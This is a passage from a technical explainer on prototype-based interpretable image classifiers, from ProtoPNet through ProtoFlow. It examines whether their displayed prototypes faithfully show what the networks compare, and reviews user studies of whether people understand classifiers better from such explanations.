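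The actual effect can be much smaller than this worst case. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) measured it for a related network, ProtoTree, whose accuracy on the birds was 82.2% both before and after they replaced the prototypes.

The third stage of training adjusts only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards 0. The aim is to avoid negative reasoning, in which a lesion counts as malignant because it doesn't resemble benign ones. If these weights reached 0 in the example, the logits would become 3.09 for malignant and 0.45 for benign, and malignant would have a probability of 93%.

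### The case for building the explanation in

The best-known argument for such networks comes from Rudin (2018), a co-author of ProtoPNet, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasons that an explanation matching the original model everywhere would equal that model, and nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it in any case.

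An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on features the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not.

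Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions need models that are interpretable by design. She suggests a rule that, for certain decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She thinks such models will often exist, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, people can probably understand at least one of them.

Rudin's argument about imperfect copies applies better to LIME than to counterfactual images. LIME's weighted sum is a substitute for the network, so it makes sense to ask how often the two disagree. A counterfactual image is not a substitute, because the classifier really does give the edited photograph a different label, and the doubts concern what a person may infer from it. Rudin also has other objections to counterfactual explanations, including that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next. Even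 where explanations are imperfect copies, Fleisher replies, as described earlier, that an explanation can be partly false and still give understanding.

### What the similarity scores settle

Rudin's case for prototype networks depends on the premise that the similarity scores determine the output, which is true of ProtoPNet. Its last layer receives only these scores and adds no constant, so a feature of the photograph can affect the label only by changing at least one score. Anyone with the scores and the weights can recompute the logits by hand.

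However, an ordinary classifier meets almost the same condition. An engineer can recompute its logits from the latent vector just as easily, but she still can't explain the decision because she doesn't know what component 412, for example, responds to. A prototype network improves on this only if a person can tell from the displayed patches what the similarity consists of.

This claim does not follow from the arithmetic. In the example, the network scored part of the photograph as very similar to a piece of ruler. The distance would be 0.1 whether the match rested on the evenly spaced marks, the straight edge or the white background. Because of projection, we know where the stored vector came from, but it is still the output of an ordinary convolutional network, and nobody can read it.

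Nauta and colleagues concede that it is not always clear why their network gives an image a high similarity score to a prototype, and suggest marking whether colour or shape mattered most. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, argue that what looks alike to people does not represent what the network computes as similar.

A displayed patch can still reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Nauta and colleagues examined a ProtoTree prototype showing a green leaf, which the network used to tell a gray catbird from a black tern. In the training photographs, the terns were usually surrounded by sky or water. A person who sees the leaf can tell that something is wrong without knowing exactly which property of it matters.

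### ProtoTree, ProtoPool, PIP-Net and ProtoViT

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species, far more than anyone can check for one photograph. ProtoTree reduces the number to about 200 by arranging them in a tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the network sends a photograph to the right with probability

$$\exp\big(-\lVert z^* - p \rVert\big)$$

where $z^*$ is the closest patch in the photograph. At a distance of 0.1, the photograph goes right with a probability of 90% and left with a probability of 10%. Its probability of reaching a leaf at the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along the way. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and the network averages these, giving more weight to the leaves that the photograph is more likely to reach.

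After training, Nauta and colleagues got the same label for 99.9% of the birds when they kept only the most probable path. This path has about 8 comparisons on average. The absence of a feature can also count as a reason, something ProtoPNet's training is designed to avoid. For example, one path identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, black wing and lack of a black stripe near the eye.

ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) present in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, lets several classes share a prototype and learns during training which classes should use it. It also changes a prototype's score to its highest similarity in the photograph minus its average similarity, which favours prototypes that represent something local. Suppose two prototypes both have a highest similarity of 2.4. One represents plain skin and matches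 nearly everywhere, with an average of 2.2, so it scores 0.2. The other matches a single spot and averages 0.3, so it scores 2.1.

PIP-Net, a later design by Nauta and others, stores no prototype vectors at all. It treats each component of the latent vectors as a prototype and applies a softmax across the components at every position, so that they compete. Raw values of 5, 2 and 1, for instance, become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) sets out, the network then keeps each prototype's strongest match $s_j(x)$ and calculates

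$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j(x), \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0$$

PIP-Net gives prototypes no negative weights, so they can only add evidence for a class. Training uses two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. This should make the prototypes less sensitive to superficial changes, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) says users often find them conceptually unclear.

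ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, replaces the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them. Each prototype consists of several small pieces that can shift relative to one another, so the pieces of a wing can still match when the bird spreads it. The network finds the closest pair of piece and image patch, sets that pair aside, and repeats this among neighbouring patches until it has matched every piece. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the piece and the patch, then adds the cosines. Four pieces with cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give a similarity of 3.0 out of a possible 4. ProtoViT keeps the projection step, which some other transformer designs omit. Ma and colleagues say that one such design, ProtoPFormer, omitted it because projection had lowered its accuracy.

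### How much accuracy does the design cost?

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on six base networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using bird photographs cropped to the bird:

| Base network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
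| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best ordinary networks on cropped photographs, but also tripled the number of prototypes. The gap was wider on uncropped photographs, where a combination of three reached 80.8% and the best competitor in the comparison reached 86.5%.

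ProtoTree reached 82.2% on the birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. But Nauta and colleagues started from a larger base network pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, so the tree may not account for the whole difference. The uninterpretable networks they list reached 85.8% and 87.5%, and averaging the predictions of five trees gave 87.2%. On photographs of 196 car models, a single tree reached 86.6% and five trees reached 91.5%, compared with 93.6% to 93.8% for the uninterpretable networks.

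Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained three of the designs on the same base network, a ResNet-50:

| Network | Birds | Cars | Animals in varied surroundings | Prototypes in use for birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 2,000 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 205 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 858 |

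PIP-Net was the most accurate on all three datasets, even though it bans negative weights. Schlinge and colleagues expected lower scores than in the original papers because their training setup differed from the procedures that worked best in those papers. They did not train an ordinary network for comparison, so their results rank the designs but don't show how much accuracy a network loses by using prototypes.

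They also found that ProtoPNet still used some negative reasoning. On the birds, it had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, even though they had started all the weights for other classes at 0. A doctor who saw only the patches that supported "malignant" would miss any that counted against it.

Rudin wrote in 2018 that prototype networks had so far been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Schlinge and colleagues still consider the accuracy problem unresolved and say that uninterpretable models usually do better on images. If so, Rudin's proposed rule would often not apply to image classifiers, because it bans a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

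## Do prototype images show what the network compares?

ProtoPNet's arithmetic guarantees only that the logits follow from the similarity scores and the weights. Suppose a ProtoPNet for skin lesions shows a doctor a piece of ruler from a training photograph next to a boxed area of her patient's photograph. She will probably conclude that the network compared the two, that it scored them as similar because they look alike, and that the few pairs on her screen were enough to determine the label. The arithmetic does not guarantee any of these conclusions.

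### What one position in the grid depends on

ProtoPNet draws the box by stretching its 7-by-7 grid of similarities over the photograph, which treats each latent vector as describing only the square beneath it. But the pixels that can affect a vector, called its receptive field, usually cover a much larger area. With filters 3 pixels wide, each position in the first layer's output depends on a region 3 pixels wide. A second layer combines three neighbouring positions, so its output depends on a region 5 pixels wide, and a third layer's on one 7 pixels wide. Each pooling step that halves the grid's width and height doubles the number of pixels each later layer adds to that width.

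*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most of the base networks used for prototypes, the receptive field at the last grid covered 100% of the image on average. The lowest average was 70%, for VGG-19. The box surrounds only the top 5% of the heatmap, so it leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score.

The same paper points out that ProtoPNet does not use the box to calculate its scores. Suppose an engineer added a step that swaps the grid's rows and columns. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, so every score and label would stay the same, but a box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left. No real network contains such a step, but a pixel can lie inside a receptive field and hardly affect the score, so researchers have to measure whether the boxes are wrong in practice.

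Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, masked the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image. They measured how much similarity to the prototype remained at the original position and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better, because it means that the highlighted pixels mattered more. They compared the stretched grid with SmoothGrad, multiplied by the image, and with PRP, which passes the similarity score backwards through the layers and divides it among each layer's inputs. These are the results for test photographs, with ResNet-50 as the base network:

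| Network and photographs | Stretched grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 142 | 132 | 121 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 176 | 141 | 136 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 190 | 164 | 130 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 181 | 168 | 142 |

The stretched grid did worst every time, and it can also make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as irrelevant if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fell on the bird. By this measure, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background with the stretched grid, but only 0.5% did with PRP.

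This casts doubt on whether ProtoTree used the green leaf described earlier to tell a catbird from a tern. The network may have matched part of the bird while the display highlighted the leaf beside it. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained their own ProtoTree, so their figures don't settle that case. An engineer should erase the leaf and see whether the score changes before calling the leaf a shortcut.

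PRP may not be the right replacement, though. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* tests heatmaps by starting from random pixels and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them, until the similarity returns to its original value. For one ResNet-18, this took 25.4% of the pixels with PRP and 96.8% with the stretched grid. For a ResNet-50, it took 100% with PRP and 97.8% with the stretched grid, so neither ranking was useful. The two tests may disagree because one removes at most 2% of a photograph, while the other starts from noise, which is unlike anything in the training data.

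### Shrinking the receptive field

PixPNet, the network that *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* proposes, avoids the problem by design. It can take its grid from an earlier layer, where each position depends on a smaller area, and it displays exactly that area. On uncropped photographs of birds, three versions gave these results:

| Base network | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels to restore, exact area | Pixels to restore, stretched grid |
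|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

Using the smallest receptive field instead of the largest lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 9.7% of the area is a square about 70 pixels across. A square that size might separate a ruler from a lesion, but an area covering half the photograph could not. The paper's claim that PixPNet is the only such network that truly localises object parts is therefore too strong for its more accurate versions.

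The comparison with older networks is also uncertain because their published accuracies may be somewhat too high. ProtoPNet's public code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and the paper found no separate validation set in the code of ProtoPNet's successors either. PixPNet was tuned on photographs separate from the test set.

### When attention carries evidence between parts

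The attention layers in a vision transformer let every patch exchange information with every other patch, so no patch has a small receptive field. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much existing networks depend on this exchange. They took the regions that a network cites in its explanations and ran each through the transformer with all other patches removed. On the bird images, accuracy fell by 40 to 48 percentage points for transformer versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points for ProtoViT.

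These networks had never processed isolated regions during training, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the fall in accuracy. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In another test, without retraining, they painted over a part of the image with its average colour. In existing networks, the part still received 75–95% of its original evidence. If a lesion classifier behaved like this, an engineer could erase the ruler and the explanation would still cite the place where it had been.

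Their own network, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and encodes each one separately. It then encodes each pair of parts together, because some evidence lies in how parts relate. The logit for class $c$ is an exact sum:

$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)} \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the vector for part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is the class's prototype for that part, and $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area. The vector $f_{uv}$ describes parts $u$ and $v$ together, $Q_{c,uv}$ is its prototype, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales.

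For a simple example, suppose a lesion has two parts of equal size, its border and its centre, and both scales are 10:

| Term | Cosine for malignant | Cosine for benign | Contribution to malignant's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| Centre | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Border and centre together | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 |

Malignant leads by 3.5. The doctor learns that 1.5 of this lead comes from the border alone. The other 2.0 comes from the pair, and she cannot use the formula to divide it.

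When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part of a photograph, this network kept only 3% of the evidence from that part. Its terms also predicted the effect of removing a part much better than other networks' explanations did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34. Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was higher than that of the interpretable networks without isolation, but its main version uses a very large transformer, so isolation may still reduce accuracy. Even with isolation, the evidence from a part depends somewhat on the rest of the photograph. The network finds the parts using features from a transformer, which can carry information from the whole image, so a change elsewhere could move a part's boundary. $w_k$ also depends on the size of the other parts.

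### Close vectors, different pictures

Even an exact box doesn't show the doctor which property of the boxed area matched. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if they and the network agree on which patches are similar. They looked for patches that the network scores as similar but that look different to a person, and for the reverse.

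In one experiment, the researchers took correctly classified photographs of birds and chose a prototype that the network had matched sensibly, such as a head matched to a head. They then searched for faint noise that lowered the prototype's similarity at the head and raised it at the stomach. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The label stayed correct, but the network now matched the head prototype to the stomach, sometimes more strongly than it had matched the real head. In a larger test, the search succeeded if it moved any of a photograph's five strongest matches to another place. It succeeded for 99.5% of 200 photographs with ResNet-18 as the base network, and for 93.0% with ResNet-34.

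Such noise does not occur by accident, and all ordinary deep networks are sensitive to it. The other experiment is more relevant to a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves marks that people hardly notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and then showed them the same test photographs with and without compression. Without compression, the best-matching prototypes often had much lower scores, and different prototypes ranked highest. The ResNet-18 version's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8%.

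That fall understates the effect because the photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests. The whole loss came from the compressed half, where accuracy must have dropped by about 71 percentage points. The network had learned to use compression as a shortcut, but its explanations showed heads and wings. If a hospital received its malignant cases from a clinic that compresses its files, a prototype that appears to show a ragged border could partly represent compression, and a viewer could not tell this from the screen.

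Training can reduce both problems, but the remedy for the first greatly lowers accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two networks on images with adversarial noise, and the search then succeeded for only 34.0% and 27.0% of photographs, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. To counter the compression shortcut, they compressed a random half of all training images, regardless of species. The ResNet-18 version then reached 76.3% on the original photographs and 74.7% on the altered set, and the scores still changed, but much less erratically. This second remedy preserves accuracy, but engineers can use it only if they already suspect compression.

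### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek took ProtoViT networks for bird species, replaced each prototype with the closest match they could find in photographs of cars, and trained the networks further. The most accurate version still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% for the largest version and from 84.5% to 77.8% for the smallest.

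The new explanations look absurd. One network matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4, and used the match as evidence that the bird was a least auklet, a small seabird. It recognised a lazuli bunting by the similarity between blue feathers and blue paint.

Good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean what they seem to mean, because a network can be accurate even with the wrong pictures. A ship's distances to three lighthouses are enough to fix its position, whatever the lighthouses look like. Similarly, a photograph's similarities to 2,000 vectors give a lot of information about where it lies in latent space, and the last layer can learn to classify from that.

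The matches may still reflect appearance, since blue matched blue, and an eye and a headlight are both round and shiny. But a network that matches on colour or roundness alone could show a bird's eye beside another bird's eye, and a viewer would assume that it had recognised an eye. The car pictures show that the matching is looser than ordinary prototypes suggest. Baniecki and Biecek also show that someone who tampers with a prototype network can make its explanations conceal the tampering.

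### Prototypes that run backwards

An invertible network can show more of what a prototype represents, because it can turn any latent vector into the one image that produces it. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) use such a network in ProtoFlow, the model presented in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*. Each ProtoFlow prototype is a bell-shaped probability distribution over latent vectors. The model uses Bayes' rule to assign a photograph to the class whose distributions make the photograph's latent vector most probable.

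A distribution has a width in each direction, which a single point lacks. Suppose one latent direction encodes a lesion's shape and another its colour, and a prototype has a standard deviation of 0.5 for shape and 2 for colour. Moving a vector by 1 from the centre lowers its log probability by

$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 2 \ \text{ for shape}, \qquad \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 0.125 \ \text{ for colour}$$

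Images sampled from this prototype would have similar shapes and many colours, so a doctor could see that shape matters more to the match than colour, which she couldn't learn from a single training patch. Real latent directions rarely correspond so neatly to one property.

ProtoFlow's results also show that a single image can misrepresent a prototype. Carmichael and colleagues trained it with and without a penalty for giving two altered copies of an image different labels. With the penalty, the image at the centre of each prototype looked good, but images drawn from the rest of the distribution were noise. Without it, the central images were blurred and uninformative but the drawn images looked like members of the class, so anyone who saw only the central images would have preferred the wrong network.

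On CIFAR-10, which consists of images 32 pixels wide in 10 classes, ProtoFlow was right 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for a ProtoPNet. It did worse on harder photographs, reaching only 59.8% on a set of flowers and 53.6% on breeds of cats and dogs. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, trained ordinary ProtoPNets that reached 72% and 82% on these datasets, though the two groups' training conditions differed. The base network available for ProtoFlow accepts images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, a size at which the tick marks on a ruler might disappear.

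Inverting the network does not show which part of the image matches the prototype either, because every latent vector in ProtoFlow depends on the whole image. To produce a heatmap, Carmichael and colleagues paste one patch of the photograph at a time into the average training image and calculate how probable the result is under the prototype. They describe this as an approximate, post-hoc method, like ProtoPNet's boxes.

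### How many matches settle a label?

A network may have thousands of prototypes, and its display usually includes only the few with the highest similarity. Soria and colleagues claim that two inputs can share such an explanation and still receive different labels. They illustrate this with a made-up network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, input A | Similarity, input B |
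|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For input A the logits are

$$s_{\text{emperor}} = 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, \qquad s_{\text{royal}} = 5 + 80 + 30 = 115$$

so the label is royal penguin. For input B the emperor logit rises to $60 + 70 + 7 = 137$ and the royal logit stays at 115, so the label is emperor penguin. If the display includes only the strongest match, both inputs get the same explanation: the bird has a royal's beak, with a similarity of 8.

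The arithmetic is correct, but the example uses invented scores rather than two photographs. It proves that the display doesn't logically determine the label, but not how often real photographs with the same display get different labels. Some combinations of scores may be impossible for any photograph to produce.

The remedy is to keep adding matches to the display until no other label is possible. Suppose the display for input A also includes the second-strongest match, the neck patch with a similarity of 3. All the hidden scores must then be between 0 and 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the crest scores 0. Even then, the logits are 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two matches are enough to guarantee the label.

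Soria and colleagues call an explanation with this guarantee an abductive latent explanation. It resembles the sufficient sets of pixels described earlier, but its elements are similarity scores. They calculated how many of the strongest matches ProtoPNets need, on average, for photographs that the networks classified correctly:

| Dataset | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 |
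| Car models | 12.3 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.9 |
| Flowers | 193.6 |
| Birds | 217.0 |

They conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, because 10 matches are usually too few. This is convincing for the birds, but the cars need 12.3 matches on average, and many car photographs could easily need fewer than 10, so the averages don't establish "nearly all". The method also allows for every combination of hidden scores within the limits, including combinations that may never occur, so a shorter display might be reliable in practice without being guaranteed.

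Their other approach uses the distances between prototypes to rule out some impossible combinations, since one known distance limits many others. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and A is at a distance of 5 from prototype B, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. The explanation must now state which of the grid's 49 positions each distance belongs to. For correctly classified birds, it needed about 671 pairs of a position and a prototype, compared with about 10,632 for the earlier method when they counted every position. For misclassified birds, it needed all 98,000 pairs. A large explanation could therefore warn of an error, but it would be too long for any doctor to read. Soria and colleagues regard this as a finding about the networks, not a fault of their method.

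A simpler last layer reduces the number of values needed to explain a logit. PixPNet adds up the ten similarity scores of each class without weights, so ten numbers fully explain one class's logit. In ProtoPNet, a full explanation of one logit takes 2,000 scores and 2,000 weights. But PixPNet's ten numbers don't show whether that class scored higher than the others. Comparing every class would take 20 scores for a lesion classifier with two classes, and still takes 2,000 for 200 bird species. IsoPartFormer adds up at most 21 terms per class, six for parts and 15 for pairs, which a person could check for two classes.

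### Do prototypes land on the same part each time?

Two further measures use labels that people have added to the bird photographs, marking the beak, wings and other parts. Consistency is the share of prototypes that match the same part in most photographs. Stability measures how often a prototype still matches the same part after someone adds noise to the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* collects these results, which include TesNet, a ProtoPNet variant with a differently organised latent space:

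| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| TesNet | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| PixPNet with VGG-16 | 69.5 | 51.6 |

Consistency has improved much since ProtoPNet, but stability has changed less, and PixPNet's is lower than ProtoPNet's. The base networks differ, so the designs may not explain all of these differences. The measures also assume that the matched region has a fixed size, regardless of the network's real receptive field. A prototype that always matches the beak could still be responding to the beak's colour.

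Newer designs can also be easier to check because they can work with fewer prototypes. In the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues described earlier, ProtoPool and PIP-Net used far fewer than ProtoPNet. Removing 90% of ProtoFlow's prototypes on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so many of the prototypes in such networks may be redundant. An engineer can test each prototype by changing the colour, shape or compression of a matched patch and recording how the similarity score changes.

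## Do people understand a classifier better after seeing these images?

An engineer can test a prototype by altering the patch it matched, but most people who use a classifier will only look at the pictures. They may then misunderstand how it decides, even when the pictures are faithful. Several research groups have tested what people learn from such pictures.

### Understanding is not satisfaction

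Asking people whether an explanation helped is the easiest experiment, but their answers are a poor guide to what they learned. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies with clinicians, describes a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of explanation. Asking people whether they would use the classifier isn't much better. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

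Two other tasks have right answers. Researchers can plant a bias in a classifier and ask people to find it, or ask people to predict the classifier's output for a new image.

People can do fairly well on both tasks without any explanation, by looking at images together with the classifier's outputs. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter's photo-cropping program. The site's users discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour. Similarly, if a doctor sorted 50 photographs by the lesion classifier's malignant score and saw rulers mainly at the high end, she would suspect that the classifier relies on them, without needing a heatmap or a prototype. An explanation has to teach people more than the images and outputs do, so a study needs a group that sees only those.

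### Finding a planted bias

Sixt and colleagues wrote a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal out of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. The program also controls the animal's colour, its posture, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the background colour. People can learn to tell the animals apart in a few minutes, and nobody has prior knowledge of them that could affect the results.

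The position of the legs ranged from 0 to 1. Between 0.48 and 0.52, both kinds of animal were equally common, so leg position didn't indicate the label. In this range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help a network predict the label. Outside it, colour gradually became random. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones, but block shape carried no information about the label in the ambiguous range. Background and posture were unrelated to the label at every leg position.

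The researchers trained an invertible network on these pictures, and it reached 96.7% accuracy. They then redrew animals with only one attribute changed, which is rarely possible with real photographs, and counted how often the network's label changed.

Each participant in the main study saw one of three displays, all with the same number of images:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, which ran from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.
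- In the counterfactual display, each row showed one animal changing as the network's output moved from one label towards the other. The researchers made these rows by running the invertible network backwards, as in the worked example earlier.
- The concept display showed patterns that an algorithm had found in one layer's activations. Example pictures with highlighted regions illustrated each pattern.

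Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and wrote down their reasons. The main study collected answers from 240 people. The researchers left out 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, and analysed the other 192. The last three columns give the share of correct answers:

| Attribute | Labels that changed with it | Baseline (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
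|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | about 3.5% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between the counterfactuals and the baseline was not statistically significant, so a gap this size could easily have arisen by chance. It may also overstate how well the counterfactuals worked, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the baseline. If the counterfactual display confused some of those 18, a fair comparison would include them.

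Participants did worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing (50%). Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and one complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. But the five concepts shown correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so this result may not hold for better concepts.

### Why colour became easier and the background harder

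The grid contains red and blue animals of both kinds. Some participants reasoned that if colour mattered, all Stretchies would have the same colour, and most of these participants missed the colour bias. In a counterfactual row, the animal stays the same while its colour changes with the output, which probably makes a weak statistical tendency much easier to notice.

The background also shifted a little. To measure how much each attribute changed, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate its value from a picture. Along a typical row, the legs changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045. Although the background changed only about a tenth as much as colour, 21 people mentioned noticing the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Another 9 thought the change was too slight to matter.

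The classifier itself produced the pictures, so no separate generator can be responsible for the change. Its output does depend slightly on the background. Changing the background alone altered 2.6% of the labels, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. But changes in shape tended to shift the output in a consistent direction, while changes in the background shifted it either way. A straight-line relationship accounted for 31% of the variation in the output when shape changed, and for under 1% when the background changed. So the 12 people were right that the background could affect the output and wrong only in thinking that it did so systematically, a distinction that a choice between "relevant" and "irrelevant" can't capture.

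The measurements also show that people can't rank features by their effect on the label just from how much each one changes in a counterfactual. Block shape changed more than colour along the rows, but changing the colour altered the label more often.

Counterfactual images therefore helped with a bias that was hard to see, but did harm by drawing attention to a feature that hardly mattered. A plain sorted grid would probably work less well for the lesion classifier than it did here, because rulers and ragged borders usually occur together in the clinic's photographs. A doctor couldn't separate their effects by looking at the grid, but she could with a counterfactual that removed only the ruler.

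Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to be difficult for methods that examine patches separately, since the position of the legs only makes sense relative to the spine. They did not test prototype networks or saliency maps, so their results provide no evidence about how well people understand prototypes.

### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested prototypes by comparing ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it as a heatmap. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. The main studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

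In the agreement task, a participant saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers photographs that the network had classified correctly:

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Picked the right one of four |
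|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high figures for wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, a heatmap that covers a bird's head looks sensible no matter which species the network predicted.

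Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that is right about 80 of 100 photographs, and she believes its predictions at the Grad-CAM rates. She would accept about 58 correct labels and 13 wrong ones, so 19% of the labels she accepts would be wrong. If she accepted every label without looking at a heatmap, 20% would be wrong. At the ProtoPNet rates, 15% would be wrong, which modestly favours prototypes.

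The study does not show how much of this misplaced belief the explanations caused, because no group saw predictions without explanations. People in such a group might have believed just as many wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues say that such a group would have had no relevant information, since the species names were hidden. These participants would indeed have had no basis for judging whether a prediction was correct, but the researchers could still have measured how often they believed one.

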